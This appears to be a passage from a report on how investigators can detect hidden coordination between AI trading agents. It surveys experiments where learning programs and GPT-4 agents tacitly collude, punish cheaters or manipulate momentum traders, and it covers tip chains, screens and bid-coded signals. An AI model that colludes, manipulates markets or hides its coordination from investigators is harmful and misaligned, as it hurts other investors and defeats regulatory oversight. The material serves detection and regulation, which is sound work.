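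Trading patterns also differed by model. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before correcting. Copies of GPT-3.5 drove the price steadily upward, and their forecasts of the next price were too high by 2.41 on average. The 20 GPT-3.5 agents had the same instructions and saw the same prices, and they made the same kind of mistake without any contact.

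This is only indirect evidence about A and B. Two agents can finish with similar portfolios after quite different trades, and when Henning and colleagues put six models into one market, each model's average portfolio ended between 669 and 690. The design may also hide some similarity. If all 20 copies in a closed market try to buy the share, they can't all succeed because nobody is selling, whereas on a real exchange they could buy from other traders. The models are also old. Reruns with fresh copies of the model that A and B used would be better evidence, provided the investigator counts how often two copies place matching orders.

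### Learning from the price alone

B may also have bought because A's purchases raised the price and B correctly inferred why. This is lawful, and it makes B's orders depend on A's without any message between them. In Galanis's experiment, groups of three agents traded a contract after receiving private clues. The results give some idea of when language models can make this kind of inference.

In the easiest setting, each agent knew the answer to one of three yes-or-no questions, and the contract paid 1 if at least two answers were yes. In the hardest setting, each agent knew a different two of the three answers, and the contract paid only if exactly two were yes. All three answers were in fact yes. The agents traded in turn. The first two agents each saw two yeses and could do no better than a price of 0.5. The third also saw two yeses, but it could have inferred the answer hidden from it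 because the second had not pushed the price to 1. If that answer had been no, the second could have worked out that exactly two answers were yes, and would have done so.

Galanis tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026. The final price was within 0.1 of the correct value in 81% of the easiest markets and in all 144 of the next easiest, but in only 17% of the hardest. Two thirds of the hardest markets ended near 0.5. Weaker models had more often been confidently wrong in the hardest markets, so the main change in the newer models was that they were less confident.

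B could therefore plausibly infer good news from a steady rise in the price, but it is less plausible that B deduced A's secret from a trade that A did not make. The agents had one advantage in the experiment, which was that they knew what kind of clue the others held and saw a full history of trades. However, models released since April may reason better than those tested.

### Contact and delay in human tipping rings

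Researchers studying how information spreads among investors have often inferred contact from similarities such as a shared school or correlated trades. In *Information networks*, Ahern (2017) objected that people with similar backgrounds may act alike without sharing information, and used court documents instead. The study covers insider trading cases that US authorities brought between 2009 and 2013, with 1,139 tips among 622 people in 183 networks. The documents name the people who communicated and sometimes give the times of their phone calls to the minute.

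Most tips went to people the tipper trusted. Of 461 tipper-tippee pairs, 23% were relatives, 35% were friends and 35% knew each other through business, with some overlap. The median pair lived 26 miles apart. Tips also tended to go to people of higher standing. The subordinate was the tipper in 63% of boss-subordinate pairs, and the child was the tipper in 70% of parent-child pairs.

One chain began in March 2007, when a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned that the software company Kronos was about to be acquired. On March 14 the analyst told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin, Roomy Khan, the same day. Khan told two former business associates and two friends, and one of those friends passed the news on. By the time the companies announced the deal on March 23, the group had made $2.9 million.

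Ahern also measured how tips change as they move away from the source. In the table, the wait is the average time a person held the information before passing it on, and the other columns describe the recipients' trading.

| Link in the chain | Wait before tipping | Median investment | Median profit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.1 days | $200,400 | $17,600 | 46.0% |
| Second | 9.2 days | $250,100 | $36,300 | 43.5% |
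| Third | 5.0 days | $280,100 | $39,500 | 29.2% |
| Fourth or later | 0.4 days | $492,700 | $86,000 | 23.0% |

Later recipients were more often professional investors. They invested more money but earned lower percentage returns, partly because they used fewer options and partly because earlier trading had already moved the price. The end of a chain is therefore hard to recognize, since someone who buys after the price has started to rise looks much like an ordinary trend follower.

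For agents, the nearest equivalent of a friendship is a way to pass text to each other, such as a shared file store or a forum where both can post. Their owners' family ties and home addresses still matter, but not if the agents made contact unprompted. The delays that occur when humans pass on tips may also disappear, because an agent can forward one in seconds.

Timing is still useful if there is a baseline to compare it with. Suppose B buys in the hour after 8 of A's 10 messages, but in only 2 of 40 other hours. That looks like a response to the messages, unless public news prompted both the messages and the purchases. Agents often write to each other because something has just happened, so the 40 comparison hours should contain similar news.

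Timing can also suggest who tipped whom, which a correlation can't do because it is symmetric. Payments can also show this. In a 2026 criminal case involving nearly 30 mergers and acquisitions, the Justice Department alleges that traders agreed to send part of their profits to the people who had supplied the information.

### Repeated well-timed trades

Insider trading inquiries used to begin mostly with a referral about suspicious trading, often from FINRA. In 2010 the SEC formed a unit that starts from the traders instead. According to Fortune (2016), it searches 15 years of trades for people who have repeatedly made well-timed trades before corporate news. By late 2016 this had led to nine cases, around 7% of the insider trading cases the agency had brought since 2014. The SEC doesn't disclose how it ranks traders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading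 Investigations* (2019). Once it finds a suspicious record, it looks for an insider who could have supplied the information. Arnold & Porter's *The SEC's "Trader-Based" Approach to Insider Trading Enforcement* (2016) quotes an enforcement official who called this "connecting patterns of trading to sources" of inside information.

The approach works because unconnected agents rarely buy the same takeover targets just before the announcement several times by chance. Suppose there are 200 takeovers in a year, and an ordinary agent has a 1% chance of buying any given target in the ten days before its announcement. Two unconnected agents then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both buying a particular target, so they share an average of 0.02 such purchases a year. The chance that they share three or more is about 1.3 in a million. Among 50 million pairs of agents, we would expect about 65 pairs to share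 at least three purchases by chance, but probably none to share four or more.

The case against Daniel Rivas shows how repetition can reveal links between traders. Rivas was a technology consultant at a large bank. Larson reported for Bloomberg News that he gave away information on about 30 deals through chains that ultimately benefited 10 people. The SEC's 2017 complaint contains a chart with Rivas as the insider and three levels of tippees. On one branch, Rivas tipped his girlfriend's father, James Moodhe, who tipped Michael Siva, a financial adviser. Siva traded for brokerage clients, earned commissions on the trades, and passed many tips to one client.

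Another branch consisted of two friends in Florida, Roberto Rodriguez and Rodolfo Sablon. They discussed the tips on an encrypted app that deleted their messages, and traded through shell companies. The SEC alleged that the two, who were inexperienced traders, turned less than $100,000 into more than $2 million in just over a year by aggressively trading options. It credited data analysis with uncovering the trades despite the deleted messages. By October 2019, it had obtained judgments against all seven defendants (SEC, 2019).

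Siva's client and the Florida friends could have traded ahead of the same deals without knowing of each other. A search for messages between them would have found nothing, because they were connected only through Rivas. An investigator examining a pair of agents should likewise look for a third party that could have reached both.

Repetition is less useful for detecting people who trade only a few times. In another case that began with data analysis, the SEC alleges that Anthony Viggiano tipped a college friend about at least four deals. The friend allegedly traded ahead of three of them and tipped others, including a second friend, who traded ahead of two. An investigator who waited for four shared purchases would have missed both friends.

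Shared models cause the opposite problem. The odds above assume that A and B choose their targets independently. Suppose instead that both run on a model that tends to pick small drug companies, so that whenever A buys a target, B has a one-in-five chance of buying it too. The two would then share 0.4 purchases a year on average, and the chance of four or more in a year rises to about 1 in 1,300. If 1,400 agents run on that model, more than 700 innocent pairs would reach four in a year. Shared purchases are therefore stronger evidence of a shared secret when one bank or law firm worked on all of the deals and the companies have little else in common that would lead a model to pick them.

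### Shared mistakes and cut connections

False information can be better evidence than a correct tip, because the company's true value can't explain it. Suppose A's files wrongly give the bid as $54, and both A and B place orders to sell at $53.90 before the announcement. Public research might have led both to buy the shares, but it is unlikely to have led both to the same wrong price. A bidder could put a different harmless error in each adviser's copy of a document, so that a leaked figure identifies the copy it came from.

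The investigator still has to check whether other agents made the same mistake. One altered headline can mislead every agent that reads the feed, and a model can supply false or misplaced knowledge from its training. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a model reading 2019 earnings calls named COVID-19 as a risk. Two copies of such a model could seem to share a secret that neither could have known at the time, when they had only learned from the same later text.

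Interrupting a suspected cause is more informative than observing it. If a vendor's feed fails for a week, all the agents that relied on it should trade less alike. If a firm blocks the route between A and B, only that pair should. Under the assumptions used in the first table, a one-way tip gives the pair a correlation of 0.87, which should fall to 0.5 once the tips stop. Detecting this drop with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 30 comparable trades before the cut and 30 after it. The analyst should also track some unconnected pairs of agents that run the same model over the same period, to check whether the whole market changed.

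In practice, B may keep trading on tips it stored in memory before the cut, or A may find another route. If the agents have stopped trading, investigators can only rerun their past decisions, which requires the original inputs, memory and model version. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a review of a trading agent might use, and replays of a decision on identical inputs were the least common in the studies they examined.

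### Fifty million pairs

All of this assumes that the investigator already suspects A and B. Searching a whole market for linked pairs is much harder. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. Suppose 50 of those pairs share secrets, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 45 guilty pairs and about 50,000 innocent ones, so a flagged pair would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty.

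An investigator can get better results by narrowing the candidates before comparing pairs, as the SEC does when it ranks individual traders. Suppose the investigator picks the 100 agents with the most suspiciously timed trades. These agents form only 4,950 pairs. If 40 of the 50 guilty pairs are among them, the same test flags 36 guilty pairs and about 5 innocent ones, so most of the flags are now correct.

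That calculation is optimistic, because the 100 agents are not a random sample. Agents that make well-timed trades before news are more likely to buy the same data or run on the same strong model, so the test will probably wrongly flag more pairs among them. If it flags 2% of innocent pairs instead of 0.1%, the 5 false alarms become 98. And if good timing put A and B on the shortlist, using it again as evidence of a link would count the same evidence twice.

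Narrowing also misses the 10 guilty pairs that were never on the shortlist, and those pairs probably traded rarely or in small amounts. Ahern suspects that the prosecuted cases are similarly biased and include too many serial traders with large stakes and too few people who used a single tip.

A second test can help instead of a shortlist if its errors have different causes from the first test's. If the first test compares trades and an unrelated, equally accurate second test looks for contact, about 40 guilty pairs and 50 innocent ones will fail both. But if both tests measure how similarly the agents trade, innocent pairs that share a model can fail both, and most of the 50,000 false alarms could remain.

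## Coordination that agents learn without communicating

An investigator may find no message, vendor or mutual contact linking A and B because the two agents have learned from past trading that both earn more when neither buys too much. This is tacit collusion, in which traders keep their profits above the competitive level through strategies that respond to one another, without agreement or messages. In explicit collusion, traders keep profits above that level by making an agreement or exchanging messages.

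Tacit collusion changes how aggressively B trades on what it already knows, whereas a tip gives B new information about a company. Tacit collusion can therefore happen even when both agents did their own lawful research. It also differs from similarity, because each colluding agent's restraint depends on the other's. Two copies of a cautious model may both place small orders, but each would still do so if the other began buying heavily.

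### Why holding back can pay

Suppose A and B regularly find the same undervalued companies. Each time, the shares trade at $40 and are worth $52, and the price rises by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares the two agents buy between them. For simplicity, both pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the agents buy | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 shares each | $48.00 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
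| 30,000 shares each | $46.00 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| A buys 45,000, B buys 30,000 | $47.50 | $202,500 | $135,000 |

Buying 40,000 shares each is the competitive outcome, because neither agent could earn more by changing only its own order. Buying 30,000 each gives the highest joint profit. But if B buys 30,000, A can make an extra $22,500 by buying 45,000 instead, so A won't keep to 30,000 unless something discourages it from buying more.

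B's later orders can discourage A from cheating. If B goes back to buying 40,000 shares, A's best response is to buy 40,000 too, which earns it $20,000 less per episode than mutual restraint did. One such episode costs A less than it gained by cheating, but two cost it more, unless A heavily discounts future profits.

### Where the experiments began

The best-known early experiment concerned shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had reinforcement learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs could see past prices but could not send messages. The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

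profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms do as well as a monopolist. If A and B averaged $175,000 in the example above, their gain would be 15,000/20,000, or 0.75. Calvano's two programs reached about 0.85 in the main experiment. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

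A high gain can mean little extra profit. Two insiders in Kyle's model can add only 6% to their profits by coordinating, so a gain of 0.85 would add about 5%.

Collusion is also harder in trading. Dou and colleagues note that Calvano's programs worked in a deterministic market where nobody had private information. A shopkeeper can read a competitor's price tag, but a trader sees only a market price, which random orders also move.

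### A market of learning speculators

Dou and colleagues extended Kyle's model to test whether collusion could survive these difficulties. The asset takes a new value each period, and a small group of informed speculators knows it. Besides the usual noise traders, there is a large population of investors who ignore news about the value and buy more when the price is lower. The market maker sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against pricing error, whereas Kyle's market maker considers only pricing error.

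The researchers then replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes how it works. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much every possible action will earn in every situation it can recognize. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

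Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on new experience. The latest result combines the profit just made with the program's estimate of what it can earn from its new situation. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it explores by trying another, but less often as training goes on. In this experiment, a program could remember only the previous period's price and asset value. Each program's only objective was its own profit, and none could send messages.

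Goldstein plots the programs' profits against the amount of random trading, alongside benchmarks for competing speculators and a perfect cartel. The programs earned more than the competitive benchmark when there was little random trading and, for a different reason, when there was a lot, but not in between.

### Punishment when prices are clear

When random trading was light, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. Each traded with restraint until the price moved further than restrained trading would explain, and then they all traded aggressively for a while. The prospect of lower profits during that period made cheating unattractive. Edward Green and Robert Porter described this kind of strategy for human cartels in 1984.

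The strategy works only if agents can detect cheating from the price. In the example, cheating by A raises the average price from $46 to $47.50. Suppose B punishes A by buying aggressively whenever the price ends above $47. If random orders typically move the price by 50 cents either way, B reacts about 84% of the time when A cheats and about 2% of the time when it doesn't. If they typically move it by $5, B reacts 54% of the time when A cheats and 42% of the time when it doesn't, so A has little reason to hold back.

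Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders cannot sustain this strategy when random trading is heavy or prices are very accurate. The traders need a price that reveals cheating, but they also need to be able to buy without moving the price so much that their profit disappears. Kyle's original market can't meet both needs, because reducing random trading there makes cheating easier to see but also raises price impact, which leaves the insiders less profit to protect. In the extended model, the investors who ignore news make collusion possible by keeping the market maker from setting a fully accurate price, and they also bear most of its cost.

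Collusion of this kind was stronger when there were fewer speculators and when the programs gave more weight to future profits. But a smaller group has less to gain from colluding, as in Kyle's model.

### Timidity learned from bad luck

When random trading was heavy, the programs earned high profits without learning to punish one another, because each had wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

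The example with A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose B buys 40,000 shares each time. A has correctly learned that it earns $160,000 on average by buying 40,000 shares and $150,000 by buying 30,000. One day A buys 40,000, and a burst of random buying pushes the price up by another $5, to $53. A loses $40,000. If α is 0.1 and we ignore later periods, A's estimate for the larger order becomes

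0.9 × $160,000 + 0.1 × (−$40,000) = $140,000

The smaller order now looks better, so A switches to it and rarely tests the larger one again. A lucky day would have raised the estimate to $180,000, but A would then have kept placing the larger order, and later results would have moved the estimate back towards the true value. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. It can also make A abandon small orders, but the same price swing changes the profit on 30,000 shares by a quarter less than on 40,000, so A is more likely to abandon large ones.

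If B has a similar experience, both agents buy 30,000 shares and earn $180,000 each, so buying less appears to be the better choice. A could now earn $200,000 by buying 40,000, but its table still lists $140,000 for that order. A would not have switched after an unlucky swing of only 50 cents, which would have lowered the estimate to $158,000. The mistake is therefore common only when random trading is heavy.

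Timid trading probably should not count as collusion. Dou and colleagues use the word for both mechanisms because both produce profits above the competitive level. But under the definition used here, tacit collusion requires strategies that respond to one another, and a timid program does not respond to other programs' restraint. Its behavior is better described as a shared error that happens to be profitable. The study's results support this distinction. Giving more weight to future profits strengthened the price trigger but made little difference to the programs' timidity, which grew when the programs gave more weight to recent results.

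The harm to the market is similar in both cases. In the example, the price rises from $40 to $46 instead of $48, so it reflects half of what the agents know instead of two thirds. Dou and colleagues found that collusion made prices less accurate and markets less liquid. When timidity was the cause, the speculators' extra profit came mainly from noise traders. A regulator worried about market quality would therefore want to know about both mechanisms, though only one involves the agents reacting to each other.

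### Agents that plan ahead

Q-learning in this basic form only reacts to past results. *Financial market fragility in the era of AI planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) gives the programs some ability to anticipate how the market will develop, and adds momentum traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

In a typical result described by Goldstein, the asset's value rises and the programs buy enough to push the price above the new value. Momentum traders follow, and the programs sell while the price is still too high. The price then falls back to the true value. For instance, if a share's value rose from $40 to $44, the programs might help push its price to $47 and sell to the momentum traders on the way down. Human traders who try this have a coordination problem, because each wants to sell before the others do. The programs solved this problem without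 communicating, using a more complex strategy related to the price trigger.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), the work shows how informed AI speculators "could coordinate" to manipulate momentum traders. How far this applies to real markets depends on how many momentum traders there are and how quickly they learn that they are losing money. Still, the result is more worrying than restrained trading alone, because the programs make prices more volatile as well as less accurate. Investigators can look for the resulting rise and fall in price, although ordinary enthusiasm for a stock can produce the same pattern.

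### Market makers and language models

Market makers could collude by keeping the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2022), Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo had Q-learning programs quote prices to clients who were sometimes better informed. The programs learned to protect themselves against informed clients, as theory predicts, but they charged more than the competitive price. The markup shrank when more programs competed, and it tended to shrink when informed clients posed a greater danger.

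In *Dynamics of Market Making Algorithms in Dealer Markets*, Rama Cont and Wei Xiong (2024) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Their dealers adjusted their quotes without sharing information and still ended with a wider gap between buying and selling prices than the competitive equilibrium would produce, so the effect isn't confined to simple tables. However, one can't tell from a wide gap alone whether the dealers punish anyone who narrows it or have merely learned badly.

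Language models may reach high prices with much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Before each decision, an agent received the market's history and its own earlier notes. The agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to collude, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. Changing a few harmless-looking phrases in the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

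That experiment involved goods with visible prices, but trading agents would have to infer from a noisy share price whether another agent was holding back. Henning and colleagues and Galanis ran newer experiments with language model traders, but they studied price bubbles and the pooling of private clues, so their results don't settle this question. Still, the pricing result shows why a search for suspicious instructions could miss the cause of coordination. A fund manager might tell an agent to "protect long-term returns" without intending collusion, and the agent might trade less aggressively as a result.

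### Whether this is just how markets work

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion". Brown counts 322 uses of its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages and points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing. The paper's abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent", so Brown asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

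Brown is right about the everyday meaning, and the point matters legally because a court may also want to see an agreement. Restraint alone is not suspicious either. Kyle's lone insider holds back to avoid moving the price, and even the competing agents in the first row of the table hold back somewhat.

But the price trigger differs from ordinary caution. When B buys 30,000 shares, A gives up $22,500 by also buying 30,000 instead of 45,000. That sacrifice makes sense for A only if it affects what B does later. Economists call such behavior collusion because it has the same effect on other people as a cartel, whatever the participants intended. One can accept Brown's complaint about the word and still think regulators should care about the behavior.

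### From simulations to exchanges

Another objection is that the experiments make collusion too easy. They use a few simple programs and train them for a very long time. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to reach stable strategies. That would take more than 3,000 years at one round per trading day, or about 36 trading days at one per second. Firms can train programs in simulated markets instead, but programs that learn to cooperate with simulated opponents might not cooperate with unfamiliar opponents on a real exchange. Language models weaken this objection because they are already trained on human writing about competition and price wars.

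The number of agents is less of a problem for coordination than it looks. Thousands of traders may be active in a stock while only two or three know something valuable about it, and only those few could gain by holding back.

The similarity of the programs matters more. Dou and colleagues gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings, which they think helps collusion but is not strictly necessary for it. They suggest that real traders may end up equally alike because many trading systems are built on similar foundation models. They compare this to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier.

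They also argue that firms might choose to keep their algorithms basic, because if one firm adopted a better one, the others would have to follow, and competition would leave them all with hardly any profit. This seems too optimistic about the firms' self-control. The first firm to upgrade could profit until the others caught up, and in the example of learned timidity, an agent that corrected its mistake would earn $20,000 more per episode. Trading firms compete hard on technology, so simple shared errors probably wouldn't last long among professionals. They might last longer among retail customers who all use the same few models.

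Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets, reasoning that AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a program that is just a table of numbers. But a real market still differs from the simulated one, and a language model may be able to tell a test from real trading. Dou and colleagues more modestly call their study a qualitative proof of concept.

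Evidence from live trading is thin. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms, so they cannot compare markets with and without learning agents. Dou and colleagues report a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behavior without human input. This is an official's observation, and it doesn't distinguish responsive strategies from similar ones. Dou and colleagues also note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. This shows that the technique is in use on a real exchange, but not that anyone colludes with it.

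The best field evidence comes from German gas stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2024) found that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software, which is what collusion between the programs would produce. But the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from changes in how they set prices, and gas stations can all see their competitors' prices. The study is a reason to take the simulations seriously, but it provides little evidence of how common the problem is in financial markets.

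### Why much of this is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. A court can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel behavior alone isn't enough. EU competition law also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement but still require some contact between competitors. Firms are allowed to adapt to what they see each other doing.

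A Nasdaq case from the 1990s shows how much an antitrust case can depend on evidence of communication. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $40⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The Justice Department sued 24 firms in 1996, and they settled. The quotes attracted attention, but the government also had evidence that traders had pressured colleagues who broke the pattern. If learning agents had produced the same quotes without communicating, an antitrust case would have been much weaker.

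A and B's principals would face more legal risk if they had agreed to use the same program because they expected it to trade less aggressively. The agreement would be between people, and the software would only carry it out. Independently buying the same popular model isn't an agreement, even if the effect on prices is identical. In a hub-and-spoke case, an investigator would therefore look at what the supplier told each customer about the others.

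Laws against market manipulation don't require two parties to agree, but they also fit poorly when agents simply trade less. Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act prohibits moving a price through a series of trades in order to induce others to buy or sell. An agent that buys 30,000 shares instead of 40,000 isn't trying to induce anyone to trade. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation can apply without proof of intent when trades give a misleading signal or hold a price at an artificial level. A regulator could argue that $46 is artificial because competition would have produced $48. But the agents' purchases were real and moved the price in the right direction, and traders generally have no duty to buy more.

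The planning agents come much closer to manipulation, since they profit by drawing in momentum traders at inflated prices. The effect on the price might be enough to establish manipulation in the European Union, but in the United States the government would have to prove someone's intent. Azzutti and Stiehl warn in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that traditional legal concepts such as intent and causation may stop working when an agent discovers a form of abuse by itself and its developers can't fully explain its behavior. As with tipping, the firm's legal position worsens once its staff notice the pattern and leave the agent running.

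Goldstein thinks the rules may need to change. Regulators have looked for communication or intent because people were thought to have trouble colluding without them, but learning programs don't seem to have that trouble. A ban based on high profits or small orders alone would also catch skilled or cautious traders, and it would be hard to tell a firm how much more its agent should have bought. A rule requiring firms to check how agents behave together before using them would be easier to follow.

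### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has been discussing this danger for more than two years. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall devoted a speech to "deep trading agents", AI strategies that operate semi-autonomously and that their human traders only partly understand. He warned that such agents could collude in ways that were illegal but hard for people to detect (Kitco, 2024). He also said that trading managers would be held responsible for harmful behavior by their algorithms. He presented these as his personal views.

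Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in the speech "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as part of a workshop on quantitative finance. The speech included the warning about collusion and market swings that Jakubowski reported, and also covered threats to the supply of liquidity. The two statements are compatible because the first was about the risk at the time and the second was about what agents could do.

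Other warnings from the Bank concern agents that act alike, which is a different problem. If many agents sell on the same headline, they can cause a crash even if none of them reacts to another's strategy. In June 2026 the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

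A firm can test its agent alone to find out how it responds to a headline, but restraint that depends on other agents appears only when they trade together. Hall recommended in 2024 that firms test their models extensively against each other before using them. But A's firm doesn't have access to B, so it can only test A against substitutes, which may not have learned the same restraint.

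## Tests that separate coordination from competition

An investigator trying to catch restraint that depends on another agent needs a prediction that holds if A and B coordinate and fails if they compete on the same information. Order size alone doesn't provide one. In the earlier example, every 1,000 shares raised the price by 10 cents, competing agents bought 40,000 shares each, and coordinating agents bought 30,000 each. If 1,000 shares raised the price by 13.3 cents instead, two competing agents would also buy 30,000 each, so an investigator who was unsure of the price impact could not tell from order size whether the agents were coordinating.

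Useful tests compare the agents' behavior with a baseline. With public data, an investigator can compare it with behavior in other stocks, markets or periods. With agent A's own records, the investigator can compare the orders A placed with those it could have placed. An investigator who controls the agents can change what A does and record how agent B reacts.

### The missing odd eighths

A screen is a search of market data for patterns that competition doesn't readily explain. In the best-known example, Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This was surprising because a dealer who wanted to buy could outbid the others by a single eighth. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared the Nasdaq stocks with 100 others of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges,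 according to Eisenbeiss (2002). It also checked innocent explanations, such as low trading activity or a preference for coarse prices that save haggling, and none accounted for the gap.

Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) documents that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on May 27, and that the average bid-ask spread in those stocks fell by nearly 50%. Apple followed on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in these shares is unlikely to have fallen that much overnight.

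However, the publicity was not a clean experiment. The SEC later found that about 100 traders had met at Bear Stearns's offices on May 24, where the head of their trade association urged them to narrow their spreads voluntarily or face regulation. Traders at the first firm to narrow its spread in Microsoft credited a recent stock split. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, cites four studies that found no such reaction to the publicity in the other stocks Christie and Schultz had examined, or in a larger sample of 300.

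Many economists doubted that Nasdaq dealers were colluding. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995) pointed out that as many as 60 dealers traded the more active stocks and that any qualified firm could join them, which should make a cartel hard to sustain. It accepted that Nasdaq's spreads were wider than those of comparable New York stocks, but suggested that the market's structure might be the cause. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offered preference trading as one such explanation. Under this practice, brokers send orders to a favored dealer whether or not that dealer quotes the best price, so a dealer gains little by outbidding the others.

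In *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, Barclay (1997) proposed a sharper test using stocks that left Nasdaq for another exchange. If high costs had kept a stock's spread wide, the spread should have stayed wide after the move. Among 472 such stocks, spreads fell dramatically for those that dealers had quoted in even eighths, but not for the rest. Benston repeated the test on more stocks and objected that many of those not quoted in even eighths already had the minimum spread of one eighth, so their spreads couldn't fall. After Benston excluded those stocks and a few with spreads of at least $1.50, the difference no longer supported collusion. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, and Benston had once reviewed the evidence on behalf of the dealers' association, though not for this paper.

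Investigators with legal powers found evidence of coordination that the public data could not show. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) draws on more than 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of recorded phone calls. By convention, dealers whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart quoted only in even eighths of a dollar. Those who broke the convention got complaints by phone, and other dealers refused to trade with some of them. The department found no sign that the dealers had met to adopt the rule, and no witness knew how it began. It still considered the convention an illegal agreement because the dealers knowingly kept and enforced it, though it called the parallel quotes alone "not conclusive".

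The SEC's most informative comparison involved Instinet, a private trading system closed to retail customers. Dealers there used odd and even eighths about equally often, in the same stocks that they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq. A preference for round numbers should have affected both systems. Instinet might explain why dealers had little need to improve their public quotes, as the Roundtable suggested, but it doesn't explain why they used no odd eighths in those quotes. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later predicted that dealers would use odd fractions more when they could quote anonymously, without fear of retaliation, and reported results consistent with this.

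The dealers settled the investors' lawsuit for $925 million. Even Benston accepted that some dealers had tried to fix prices, so the remaining dispute is about how widely they succeeded. The large number of dealers was a poor reason to dismiss the screen, because refusals to trade helped make them comply.

Anyone with historical quotes can run such a screen. Its false positives come from market rules, habits and, increasingly, shared software. If a popular model tended to quote round prices, thousands of unconnected agents using it could produce the same absence of odd-eighth quotes.

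### Messages hidden in public bids

Traders can also communicate through their bids. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licenses for mobile phone frequencies. Bidding took place in rounds, with all the licenses open at once, and after each round the FCC published who had bid what. Bidders could name any whole-dollar amount above the minimum, so they could encode a message in the last three digits of a large bid at almost no cost.

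*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between the phone companies USWest and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid at $287,000. The last three digits of USWest's bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod had to pay more to win Waterloo back, and then bid for Rochester again. USWest next bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another market McLeod wanted. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester, and USWest won it.

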